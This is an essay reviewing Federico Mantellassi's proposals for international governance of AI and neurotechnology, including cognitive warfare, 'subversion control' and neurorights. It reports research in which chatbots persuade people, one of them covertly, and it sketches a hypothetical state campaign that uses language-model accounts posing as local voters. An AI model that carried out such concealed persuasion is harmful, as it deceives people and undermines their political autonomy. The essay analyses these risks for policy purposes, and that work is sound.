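# Federico Mantellassi on governing AI and emerging technologies internationally

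## Who Mantellassi is and why he wants international rules

Federico Mantellassi is a security researcher in Geneva. He studies how new technologies, mainly artificial intelligence (AI) and devices that connect to the brain, affect war and relations between states. Since 2022 he has argued that rules for these technologies should come before their most dangerous uses become practical. He worked at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) from 2018 and later moved to the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). He has written little on the subject. He wrote a few short commentaries alone and most of the detailed proposals with co-authors, usually Jean-Marc Rickli, GCSP's Head of Global and Emerging Risks.

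### Two institutions in Geneva

Mantellassi's GCSP profile, *Mr Federico Mantellassi*, lists a bachelor's degree in international studies from Leiden and a master's in intelligence and international security from King's College London. His documented role in GCSP's teaching was organisational. He helped run its executive education and coordinated the annual Geneva Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge. He then became a research and project officer, working on AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology.

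GCSP is an international foundation supported by the Swiss government and governed by 54 member states, according to the front matter of Rickli and Mantellassi (2024), *The War in Ukraine*. It teaches, does research, and hosts dialogue between governments and experts, but it does not make rules.

Mantellassi also coordinated GCSP's Polymath Initiative, which Rickli founded and directs. GCSP launched it in May 2021 to counter what its *The Polymath Initiative* calls "silo thinking", in which scientists develop technologies with little thought for policy and policy fails to keep up with the science. The initiative offers a two-year fellowship to working specialists in AI, cybersecurity, neurotechnology and synthetic biology. Fellows attend GCSP's workshops and courses in the first year and can write for its publications in the second. GCSP hopes they will then act as "translators" between laboratories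 and governments. The Didier and Martine Primat Foundation has paid for fellowships from the start, and the EA Funds Long-Term Future Fund is paying for two of the four places in the 2025–2027 cohort.

The fellows appear repeatedly in Mantellassi's work. He quotes one of the first fellows, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, in a 2022 commentary. Another, the neurotechnology researcher Ricardo Chavarriaga, wrote a 2023 paper with him and Rickli.

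Mantellassi moved from GCSP to UNIDIR between April 2024 and November 2025, though neither institution's profile of him gives the date. Rickli and Mantellassi's April 2024 paper described him as a GCSP officer, while the web page for the same paper, GCSP's *The War in Ukraine* (2024), now lists him as a former one. By November 2025 he was a researcher in UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, the post that UNIDIR's *Federico Mantellassi* still lists.

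UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the UN that relies on voluntary contributions. Its director reports on its activities to the General Assembly, and the United Nations (2024) circulated the report for 2023. Mantellassi works for a UNIDIR programme that studies what particular innovations mean for international security and brings governments and experts together to discuss them. Seven governments and Microsoft fund the programme.

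UNIDIR, a UN institute, publishes Mantellassi's recent papers, but they are not UN policy. It prints in them that the views are "the sole responsibility of the individual authors" and do not necessarily represent those of the UN, the institute or its sponsors. GCSP attached a similar disclaimer to his earlier work, and his proposals bind neither institution.

His public appearances add little to the record of his views. UNIDIR's annual Innovations Dialogue, held in Geneva on 24 November 2025, was about neurotechnology (UNIDIR, *Peace and security in the age of neurotechnologies*, 2025). The programme (UNIDIR, 2025) lists him as moderator of the panel on implications and risks, a role that mostly involves asking questions. The speakers were the lawyer Noam Lubell, Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe and his UNIDIR colleague Yasmin Afina. Mantellassi then helped to draft the institute's report on the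 event, *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (Grand-Clément, He and colleagues, 2026), as one of five contributors.

### What he wrote alone and what he wrote with others

GCSP's publication lists credit Mantellassi alone with a November 2020 piece on disinformation, three April 2022 commentaries on AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology, and a February 2023 article on digital authoritarianism. His GCSP profile also credits him alone with a March 2022 paper on the security implications of metaverses, but the Polymath Initiative's list adds Rickli as a co-author.

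The rest of his work is joint. In 2022 he wrote a chapter with Valentin Julliard and Rickli on what the war in Ukraine implied for future warfare, and in 2024 he wrote the longer study of that war with Rickli alone. He and Rickli also wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, a chapter in a book about defence innovation. The two papers that matter most for governance, both from 2023, are GCSP's *Neurotechnologies*, written with Chavarriaga and Rickli, and *Peace of Mind*, a policy brief on cognitive warfare written with Rickli and Gwyn Glasser. At UNIDIR he was first author, with his colleague Edward Madziwa, of the primer *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025).

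Nobody outside these partnerships can tell which author first had which idea. Mantellassi's own views are documented only in the short pieces, which are better at identifying problems than at designing remedies.

### The terms he works with

A dual-use technology has civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones. Mantellassi's standard example is the brain-computer interface, a system that translates brain activity into commands or data for a machine, and sometimes sends signals back. A paralysed patient can use one to move a prosthetic arm, and a soldier might one day use one to steer a swarm of drones. Banning the device would also take it away from patients, so rules for dual-use technology usually have to restrict particular uses, which are much harder to observe than objects.

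Brain-computer interfaces are a form of neurotechnology, the devices and procedures that record, interpret or alter the activity of the nervous system. Some neurotechnologies require surgery, such as deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes inside the brain. Others sit on the skin, such as the headbands already sold in shops that read the brain's electrical activity to help people concentrate or meditate. Mantellassi and Madziwa note that AI has made brain signals easier to decipher, so progress in one field speeds up the other. In 2022 Mantellassi described brain-computer interfaces as systems that carry signals both ways, but the 2025 primer also includes those that carry them only one way.

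Arms control means agreements between states, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, that limit which weapons they may have or how they may use them. International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how armed conflict may be fought and protects people who are not fighting, whatever weapons are used. It therefore already covers an AI system that picks out targets, even though no treaty mentions such a system by name.

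Both of these bind the states that accept them. Soft law, by contrast, consists of principles, declarations and recommendations that states agree on without legal obligation, such as the OECD's 2019 recommendation on responsible innovation in neurotechnology. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, places soft law second among four levels of governance for neurotechnology, above self-regulation and below binding national rules and international human rights law.

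In a multistakeholder process, companies, scientists and civil society take part in making rules alongside governments. All three are non-state actors, a term for any person or organisation that is not a government. The term also covers terrorist groups, so a reader of this literature has to check each time whether it refers to participants in rule-making or to people the rules are meant to keep away from a technology.

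### The 2022 commentary on AI

Mantellassi set out his general view of AI in the first of three commentaries for GCSP's *In focus* (2022), published on 4 April, some months before ChatGPT appeared. The commentary is short, written for a general audience, and mostly lists harms.

He begins with social media. Platforms use machine learning to choose what each person sees, and they tune it to keep people on the site. Posts that are sensational, emotional or in line with what the user already thinks do this better than balanced ones. Echo chambers and polarisation are side effects. States and other organisations then learned to exploit these systems in elections and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

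AI can also fabricate the material that spreads this way. By 2022 people were already using language models to write misleading news articles. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) were mostly hurting women, whose faces people put into pornography. The danger to international security was still a forecast. Mantellassi thought a convincing fake might one day cause a diplomatic incident, and that people might stop trusting what they see and hear.

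Biased data is a less visible problem. Algorithms help decide who gets a loan, a job or a longer prison sentence, and they learn from records that reflect existing inequality, so they tend to repeat it. Because it is nearly impossible to see why such a system reached a particular decision, discrimination can go undetected and nobody has to answer for it.

Mantellassi discusses surveillance under the heading "digital authoritarianism", but he considers AI surveillance very easy to abuse rather than unlawful in itself. His main example is China, for its social credit system and its treatment of the Uighurs, but he also accuses Google and Facebook of building an economy on the collection of personal data inside democracies. He says that China exports a model of government along with its surveillance technology, that the United States promotes its own model in a similar way, and that the fear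 of falling behind tempts both to treat ethics as a delay. He ends his list with autonomous weapons, reporting doubts that anyone can predict, explain or take responsibility for what they do.

None of this requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Mantellassi defines as AI that can outperform humans in most cognitive tasks. In 2022 he thought AGI was still far off but argued that the serious challenges would arise before then. In October 2026 *The Free Press Journal* reported that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. Other experts expected slower progress. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in June 2026, the median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming this happens this century.

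His remark about AGI is dated, but his argument never depended on AGI being far off. His list of harms does look thin now. Apart from the unpredictable weapons, every harm on it comes from people who misuse AI or deploy it carelessly, and he does not discuss humans losing control of a very capable system.

Mantellassi closes by demanding "strong normative and legal frameworks" for developing and deploying AI, meaning both shared expectations about conduct and law. He wants them to grow out of the ethical guidelines that governments and international organisations have issued, researchers' work on biased algorithms, and campaigners' efforts to raise awareness. He does not say which body should write the law or which harm it should deal with first. This matters because a national parliament can legislate on biased loan decisions by itself, but can do much less about a foreign government that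 floods its elections with fabricated news.

### Ethics and security by design

All three commentaries carry the same note on their purpose, which calls their approach "ethics and security by design". The idea is that people can identify and reduce a technology's risks early if they put ethics and security at the core of its development, instead of leaving regulators to add them afterwards. This also explains why the series belongs to the Polymath Initiative, since scientists need to know what to guard against if safeguards have to be built in during development.

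This is vague as a method, because the note describes no test that a developer must pass and no authority that would check. The companion pieces at least show what Mantellassi means by "early".

In GCSP's *In focus* of 11 April 2022, Mantellassi concedes that most of the neurotechnology he discusses had not left the laboratory. He still wants regulation to start at once, because by the time the technology matures "it would be far too late". His nearest-term concern is brain data, which reveals more about a person than almost any other kind of data and which consumer devices will give to companies that already collect everything they can. He reports growing support for neurorights, proposed human rights that would protect the mind, such as a right to mental privacy. He also worries that existing inequalities will widen if only the rich can buy enhanced abilities. A more distant concern is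 "brain hacking". Knowing how to suppress anxiety or depression also means knowing how to cause them, and someone could turn that knowledge into a weapon.

Mantellassi wrote that experimenters had already controlled the behaviour of mice in a rudimentary way and that similar methods would soon work on people. The mouse experiments were too little evidence for that prediction. He is much more cautious in the 2025 primer, in which he and Madziwa describe military neurotechnology as at an early stage and offer only a preliminary map of its risks.

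The piece on synthetic biology, GCSP's *In focus* of 18 April 2022, is the best argued of the three, partly because Mantellassi gives figures and repeatedly guards against alarmism. Synthetic biology is the engineering of organisms to give them new abilities. He reports that over twenty years, synthesising genes had become a thousand times cheaper and sequencing them a million times cheaper. Techniques were also getting simpler, a trend he calls "de-skilling". In 2017 researchers recreated the horsepox virus in the hope of making a better smallpox vaccine, and experts warned that others could misuse the method. Mantellassi cites Esvelt's view that credibly identifying a virus as capable of causing a pandemic gives thousands of people a weapon.

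But he also calls the fear of deadly viruses made in garages overblown. He thinks most amateur biologists act responsibly, and that the most dangerous procedures still take expertise, money and time that few people have. He concludes that governments should keep this barrier high, with international safety standards in place before new techniques test them.

Rule-makers who act this early have to guess at uses nobody has seen yet, and a bad guess can hold back a treatment that someone needs. Mantellassi knows this and cites the neuroethicist Marcello Ienca on the fine line between preventing misuse and stifling a technology that relieves suffering, but he does not say how to find that line. By his own account, the approach also fits AI worst of the three, because social media algorithms were already doing the damage he describes in 2022 and it was too late to build in safeguards from the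 start.

Of the three pieces, only the one on synthetic biology addresses its demand to "the international community". The case for international rules is easiest to make there, because a pandemic crosses borders and lax standards in one country endanger all the others. With AI the reason is rivalry, since a state that expects its competitors to cut corners has little wish to restrain itself alone. In 2022 he asked for safeguards and "adequate governance frameworks" for neurotechnology but left open who should adopt them. He and his co-authors took up that question the following year.

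## Extending arms control to manipulation of the mind

In *Peace of Mind*, published in August 2023, Rickli, Mantellassi and Glasser propose that states limit covert manipulation of one another's populations, much as arms control limits weapons. They call this "subversion control".

They reason that AI and neurotechnology are removing the limits that used to keep subversion weak, and that the law on the use of force does not cover subversion because it deals with physical violence. They also argue that, without rules, states will race to build these tools and will be tempted to use them first. These claims can be tested separately, and some are stronger than others.

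### What counts as cognitive warfare

Subversion is covert, non-military action that exploits an adversary's own institutions or society against it. Rickli and colleagues take this definition from Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), a study of why cyber operations fall short of expectations. They define cognitive warfare as any subversion that pursues strategic ends by targeting how people understand and decide. They call this a working definition because the field has not agreed on one.

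They distinguish cognitive warfare from information warfare, which tries to control the flow of information, as a government does when it blocks a news site or buries it under thousands of posts. Cognitive warfare tries to control how people respond to the information they get.

In practice the line is blurry. The authors also quote a much narrower view, on which cognitive warfare must involve weaponised neuroscience. Their main example, Russia's activity before the 2016 US election, fits their own definition but not this one, because it used fake social media accounts and no neuroscience. NATO circles developed the concept, and in October 2025 Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, still described it as an emerging idea that nobody had formalised into a doctrine or a domain of war.

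### Has AI removed the old limits on subversion?

Rickli and colleagues list four things that used to hold subversion back:

- **Resources.** Preparing spies and getting them into an adversary's institutions is expensive.
- **Coordination.** Many different actions, often over years, have to add up to one result.
- **Scope.** Shifting national opinion means reaching a large part of the nation.
- **Granularity.** Manipulation works on individual minds, so the operator has to know what moves a particular person or group.

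Only powerful states could manage all this, and they usually gained little from it. Russia's long campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation in Ukraine, for example, did not achieve its strategic goals.

The authors expect AI to loosen all four limits. Models generate content cheaply, software coordinates networks of bots, social media provides an audience, and profiling matches the message to the person. They think a chatbot could learn which topics and times of day leave someone most open to influence, and keep refining this during the conversation. Brain-computer interfaces might eventually produce false perceptions directly. Barriers to entry would become "negligible" for both states and non-state actors.

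In 2023 this was mostly a forecast, but researchers have since measured part of it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance.

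| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching on the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, and professional canvassers by just under 7 pence.

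AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

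So AI has made skilled persuasion abundant, which supports the claim about resources. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid and had agreed to a conversation, and the political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A foreign intelligence service would have to get that attention some other way.

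Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to testing covert manipulation. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open argument.

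This is awkward for a theory about covert influence, but the chatbot in this experiment hid that it was trying to persuade, whereas a state could let its chatbot argue openly and hide only who was paying for it. That would still be subversion under the 2023 definition, and it could draw on the much stronger effect, provided that people chose to join the conversation. The experiment also covered only one policy and a chatbot that waited for its subject to come up, so it does not rule out that a pushier design would work better.

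The evidence on the other limits is mixed. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, against $100 for traditional campaigning, once the price of reaching people is included. That saving is real, but it hardly makes the cost barrier negligible. On granularity, he notes that tailoring messages to a person's attitudes and demographics had little effect in a study of 42,000 people, while including more facts had a much larger one. If that is right, AI persuades well without the fine-grained profiling that was a concern in the 2023 brief.

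Neither experiment tested coordination, and Maschmeyer gives a reason to doubt that automation solves it. He found that the speed, intensity and control of cyber operations trade off against one another, so an operator who wants a faster or bigger effect tends to lose control of it. Rickli and colleagues rely on his work but leave this finding out. Maschmeyer studied the conflict between Russia and Ukraine before today's language models, and AI may have eased the trade-off since, though nobody has shown that it has.

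The brief's evidence is weakest on scope. For 2016 it cites 263.5 million engagements with Russian content on Facebook and Instagram, at least 50,000 bots on Twitter and more than 3,000 fake accounts. These figures measure what the operation put out and how often people reacted to it, but they do not show that anyone changed their mind or their vote. The brief nevertheless says that the campaign contributed to polarisation and disrupted the election. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, had criticised this habit in 2020, finding that policy on disinformation relied mainly on its presumed impact.

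Rickli and colleagues concede that these operations have a "mixed track record" and that the lack of rules has not been catastrophic so far, so their case depends on future developments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that these have not arrived yet and that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. A successful covert operation would be hard to detect, which weakens this argument. Still, if the barriers had collapsed, there should be some trace of it after three years of much better models.

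The claim about neurotechnology has even less support, so for now the argument about subversion applies only to AI. The paper lists brain scanners among the tools that could expose a target's thoughts, but some of these are room-sized machines that need the subject to lie still, so nobody can use them secretly on an electorate.

### Law built around physical force

The legal claim is easier to accept. The authors argue that IHL and arms control agreements define an "attack" or a "weapon" by physical force, territory and visible effects such as injuries and destruction. A campaign that persuades a minority to stay at home on election day causes neither, so these definitions don't cover it. States that use hybrid tactics, which mix military and non-military means, already take advantage of this gap.

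But a broader definition of "attack" would not close most of the gap, because IHL applies only during armed conflict and election interference usually happens in peacetime. The change would help with manipulation during a war but would not cover the 2016 case. It could also backfire, since a government that can call a disinformation campaign an attack has a better excuse to respond with force. The separate regime the paper proposes would avoid both problems.

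### The temptation to strike first

Rickli and colleagues think states will race to turn AI and neurotechnology into weapons because each fears falling behind. They also draw on offence-defence theory, which holds that war becomes more likely when attacking is easier than defending. Cognitive attacks are hard to notice and easy to deny, so a state that might be under attack without knowing it has a reason to act first.

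The analogy with a military first strike is weak. In a nuclear crisis, striking first helps if it destroys the missiles the other side would use to retaliate. Manipulating a foreign electorate leaves the other government's chatbots and troll farms intact, so it can quickly retaliate in the same way. Fading effects further weaken the incentive to act first, because an early start achieves little if most of the change is gone within months.

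A state that expects no punishment will try subversion whether or not it fears an attack, because it has so little to lose. The paper also makes this point, which is a better argument for rules than the one about first strikes. It also suggests that rules will work only if they make states more likely to be caught or make the consequences of being caught worse.

### What subversion control would contain

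The proposed regime would consist of rules of responsible behaviour, red lines, bans and soft law, covering both subversion and the technologies that enable it. It is intended as a counterpart to neurorights, aimed at the tools that threaten the mind.

The proposal includes no draft rule, names no forum and gives no example of something a state would have to stop doing, so it rests mostly on the analogy with arms control. Inspectors can count missiles, but subversion control would run into the usual difficulty with dual-use technology, because the tools are the same language models that companies use for customer service.

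The difficulty of detecting cognitive attacks, part of Rickli and colleagues' case for the regime, also makes it harder to enforce. If nobody can tell when an attack is under way, a government that keeps its promise looks the same as one that cheats well, and governments have reason to suspect each other. Rickli and colleagues recommend monitoring technology to anticipate new developments, but they do not discuss verifying compliance.

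A treaty can still be useful despite this. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in breach of it. Most governments still value the treaty because it made such weapons illegitimate and gave other states a standard to invoke once the cheating came out. Subversion control might similarly help to shame states after a breach, but it would do much less to provide the reassurance beforehand that the authors' worry about arms races calls for.

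### Where ordinary politics ends

Every election campaign tries to affect how people understand and decide, and most have strategic objectives. Only the word "subversion", which requires secrecy and an adversary, keeps ordinary politics out of the definition of cognitive warfare. The definition would also exclude an openly funded state broadcaster and a foreign leader who endorses a candidate on television.

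Not all of the examples fit the definition. Rickli and colleagues count recruitment by Al-Qaeda and Islamic State as cognitive operations, though much jihadist propaganda was open about who made it. They also observe that these operations work by winning over independent people, who then spread the message. A post that begins as subversion on a fake account becomes protected speech when a citizen believes it and shares it, so a rule that applied to the message wherever it appeared would also regulate that citizen's speech.

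An international ban on covert influence also carries a danger that the paper does not discuss. Governments that fear their critics could describe foreign funding for journalists or human rights groups as subversion, and the ban would give them a respectable-sounding reason to shut such groups down. Some of that funding is discreet because the recipients would otherwise go to prison.

The authors want scholars to work out thresholds for an "attack", a "weapon" and an "injury" in the cognitive domain, and they warn that borrowing words from physical war has already confused the debate about cyberspace. This is sensible, but it means that the regime's central terms are not yet defined. Catena and colleagues recommend a test to the EU that shows what such a threshold might look like. The criteria are whether an operation hides its source or purpose, intends harm, causes disruption out of proportion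 to any benefit, and interferes covertly to destabilise a society. The test would easily clear an honest campaign, but the criteria on intention and proportion would still leave plenty of room for dispute.

### A covert campaign before a foreign election

Suppose a state wants a friendlier government in another country. Six weeks before that country's election, the state opens thousands of accounts on messaging apps and uses a language model to run each one in the guise of a local voter who likes to talk about energy prices and favours a particular party. The arguments are open and mostly truthful, and the only lie is about who is making them.

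IHL does not apply, because there is no armed conflict, and no arms control treaty covers chatbots. The most relevant rule is the principle of non-intervention in customary international law, which Rickli and colleagues do not discuss. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not use coercion over matters that another state is entitled to decide freely, including its choice of political system. An election is plainly such a matter. It is less clear that the campaign is coercive, since these voters have heard arguments and can still vote as they like. Lawyers disagree about whether large-scale deception is enough. The brief's claim that no governance framework exists is therefore too strong, although the existing rule might well fail in this case. The target state's own election law may forbid the campaign, but its police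 cannot arrest people in a foreign capital.

Subversion control could add a rule that does not depend on coercion. For instance, states might promise not to use automated accounts that conceal their sponsor to influence a foreign election. A campaign that did so would be a breach whatever its effect, which would help because nobody could show what the effect was. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, chatbots that researchers tested before real elections moved opinions of a less favoured candidate by roughly 10 points in Canada and Poland and by about 2 to 4 in the United States, but seldom changed how people planned to vote. A rule about concealment also would not restrict open political speech.

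Proof would still be the hard part. The messaging company could notice thousands of accounts that behave alike. If the campaign used a commercial model, the AI company might have logs, but if the state ran an open-weight model on its own servers, nobody outside the state would have them. Intelligence agencies might trace the accounts to a contractor, but they would then have to connect the contractor to a government, and publishing the evidence could expose their sources.

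Romania's constitutional court annulled the country's presidential election on 6 December 2024, after a little-known far-right candidate won the first round. Rickli and his colleague Tobias Knappe discuss the case in GCSP's *Enhancing Cognitive Security and Societal Resilience to Counter Cognitive Warfare* (2025). Declassified intelligence suggested Russian interference, largely through artificial accounts on TikTok, and Russia denied it. A court can void an election without establishing which government is responsible, but an international body asked to find a breach would have to establish this. Private conversations would give it much less evidence than the public videos in the Romanian case.

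### Resilience in the meantime

Until such a regime exists, Rickli and colleagues want states to build societal resilience, the ability of a population to withstand manipulation. This would start in basic education, with lessons about the weaknesses of digital media. They also want international regulation of the enabling technologies.

Before the 2023 brief called for resilience, Mantellassi had argued for it on his own in GCSP's *#OnlyTogether can we stop the spread of disinformation; democracy depends on it* (2020), a short piece written after that year's US election. It proposes media education from a young age, algorithms that do not reward divisive content, data-privacy laws that limit targeting, and more care from users about what they share. He also warned that overly aggressive control of platforms could set a precedent for censorship. The brief could have used that warning in its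 discussion of bans.

Recent experiments give some support for resilience. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that teaching people a little about AI helps protect them against its political persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card that showed people a chatbot's actual instructions before they talked to it. The conversations covered 60 British policy positions, chosen because AI had been good at changing minds about them. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive.

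But *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, found that AI was not detectably less persuasive when participants knew it would try to change their minds. Belief still fell by about 9 points. The results may differ because of the subject, since evidence against a conspiracy theory can remain convincing whoever supplies it. Disclosure also requires the operator's cooperation, which a covert operator will not give. General education does not require it, so it is the more useful defence in the election example, but it will not make voters reliable at spotting false claims. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues hardly noticed when a persuader's claims were false.

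In 2020, Mantellassi also suggested data-privacy law and changes to platforms' algorithms. Data-privacy law now looks less useful against chatbots than it did against targeted advertising, because personalisation makes chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Changing the algorithms looks more promising, because platforms decide who gets attention, and Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

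## Which instruments should be used and who should take part

The proposal for subversion control left open who would write the rules and what legal form they would take. Mantellassi and two co-authors had worked on both questions a few months earlier in *Neurotechnologies: The New Frontier for International Governance*, which GCSP published in April 2023. The lead author, Ricardo Chavarriaga, chaired an industry group on brain-machine interfaces at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards. The paper covers how to make rules more fully than any other text Mantellassi has signed, but only for neurotechnology.

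### Five recommendations

Because nobody can predict how neurotechnology will develop, Chavarriaga and colleagues want a standing system to monitor new devices, their reported and expected effects, and the policies that already apply to them. Some harms appear only once many people use a device, or once somebody finds a malicious use for it. The system would build on the observatories that the OECD, UNESCO and the EU run for innovation policy and technical standards.

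They also want a mix of treaties, national laws, soft law, technical standards and ethical recommendations. A hospital implant, a meditation headband and a soldier's headset reach users by different routes and fall under different regulators, so no single instrument would fit all of them. The authors call for "seamless integration" of these instruments but don't say which one suits which risk.

The process for agreeing on all this should be global and multistakeholder, and it should include minorities and the people the technology is most likely to hurt. A few countries, mostly rich and Western, develop most neurotechnology, but it will affect everyone. The talks should also be coordinated with those on AI, data protection, bioethics and bioweapons. Journalists, policymakers and heads of organisations need a balanced understanding of the technology, because the public can't take part in decisions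 about it without having heard of it.

The five recommendations describe a good process more than good rules. The paper calls for limits on "certain uses" but names none. Leaving them unnamed is defensible when most of the devices are still in laboratories, but it makes it hard to tell whether a process that followed all five recommendations had achieved anything.

### What already existed in 2023

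The paper reviews seven earlier efforts. It describes some of them without judging them.

| Initiative | Legal force | Content | View taken in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation (2019) | Soft law | Nine principles for responsible innovation | An important step and a possible basis for later rules |
| Council of Europe action plan (2020) | Work programme | Includes a check on whether existing human rights are enough | Described without a verdict |
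| UNESCO bioethics committee report (2021) | Advice | Urges states to legislate and guarantee neurorights, and companies to adopt codes of conduct | Described without a verdict |
| Neurorights (proposed in 2017) | None by themselves | New human rights for the mind | Influential but disputed |
| Chile's constitutional amendment (2021) | Binding | Protection of brain activity and brain data | A pioneer whose critics show that law must be easy to update |
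| Spain's Digital Rights Charter (2021) | Guidance for public authorities | One article mentions neurotechnology | A softer approach, with no further verdict |
| US Food and Drug Administration guidance (2021) | Guidance for manufacturers | Testing of implanted brain-computer interfaces | A sign that regulators see the need to act early |

The OECD recommendation is the best model in the table. It took five years of talks with governments, companies and researchers, and it was the first international statement on the subject that states had negotiated. Yet a few pages later the authors write that ethical recommendations have had little effect on companies, which would mean that even this one has mostly failed to influence the people who build the devices.

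Two groups independently proposed neurorights in 2017, one around Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno in Zurich and the other around the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste in the United States. Critics reply that existing law already protects privacy, consent and equality, so new rights would add confusion but no protection. Chavarriaga and colleagues report this dispute without taking a side. Mantellassi also took no side in GCSP's *The challenges of neurotechnology* (2022), asking only for "explicit and rigorous" governance of brain data.

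The UN Human Rights Council has since leaned towards the critics. In a 2025 resolution asking for guidelines on neurotechnology, quoted in GESDA's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind*, the Council stressed "the importance of applying the existing human rights framework". It also conceded that the technologies may lack adequate regulation.

Chile tested the other approach. Its amendment requires science to respect physical and psychological integrity, and lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe it more broadly, as protecting mental privacy and free will, though it does not mention free will. They say critics object that nobody agrees on what free will is. A strict reading of "mental integrity", another disputed term, could even stop neurosurgeons from operating. A separate, more ambitious bill would have regulated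 every neurotechnology device like a medical device and banned the sale of brain data by treating it as an organ.

Chile's Supreme Court soon applied the amendment. In August 2023 it ordered Emotiv, a US company that sells brain-reading headsets, to delete the data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for neurorights. The ruling weakens the complaint that courts could never apply the amendment, but it doesn't settle whether Chile needed it, because the court also relied on older privacy protections.

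### Acting too early or too late

Early rules risk blocking useful inventions, but if regulators wait for evidence, companies and users will already depend on the technology and change will be expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. The 2023 paper, which takes it from a later OECD article, proposes law that is "lean and flexible enough" for legislators to update as knowledge improves.

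For that to work, somebody needs both the power to update the law and a reason to do it. A constitution is the hardest kind of law to change, so it seems poorly suited to rules on an immature technology. Chile's amendment partly avoids this problem because it sets out a principle and leaves the details to ordinary legislation.

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a more elaborate mechanism. The European Commission must review the list of banned practices every year. It can also add to the list of high-risk uses unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Mantellassi has taken no documented position on the Act, but the mechanism is close to what he and his co-authors asked for.

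It also exposes a weakness in their answer, because a law that is easy to tighten may be just as easy to relax. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The main duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, citing delays in the technical standards that companies need. The proposal was part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive. The missing standards are a fair reason for delay, but competitiveness is the pressure that Mantellassi keeps warning about, and the 2023 paper has no test for whether a change updates the law or weakens it.

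Grand-Clément and colleagues returned to the Chilean case in UNIDIR's 2026 conference report, which Mantellassi helped to draft. Drawing on remarks by Chile's ambassador in Geneva, Claudia Fuentes-Julio, they call it simplistic to assume that regulation always stifles innovation. They also warn that early rules can rest on an "inflated sense of possible harm", which is a reason for caution about Mantellassi's 2022 prediction about mind control. The report mostly summarises what speakers said, though, so it is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

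### One headband, several sets of rules

Technological convergence is the merging of fields such as AI and neuroscience, so that the risks of one carry over to the other. For example, a brain-computer interface that relies on AI tends, like other AI systems, to work badly for people who are missing from the training data. Chavarriaga and colleagues think this risk is considerable, because most brain research comes from high-income countries and neuroscientists still understand differences between the sexes poorly. Because AI requires so much data, companies and governments also have a reason to collect brain recordings in bulk. By 2025 Mantellassi and Madziwa had added the risk of hallucination, where a system might confidently report a thought or intention that the user never had.

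Suppose a European haulage company gives its drivers headbands that detect fatigue. The headbands have no medical purpose, so the strict rules for medical devices probably don't apply. Data protection law covers the recordings. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but under its preamble fatigue doesn't count as an emotion, so the company may measure it. If a software update lets the same headbands detect anger, the company is probably breaking the ban.

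A regulator who looked only at neurotechnology, or only at AI, could easily miss that change. The example supports the authors' case for coordination. It also supports their case for a mix of instruments, because each of these laws covers something the others don't. Centre for Future Generations' *Navigating the Neurotechnology Frontier* raises a related worry that EU rules written for technology as a whole may cope badly with convergence.

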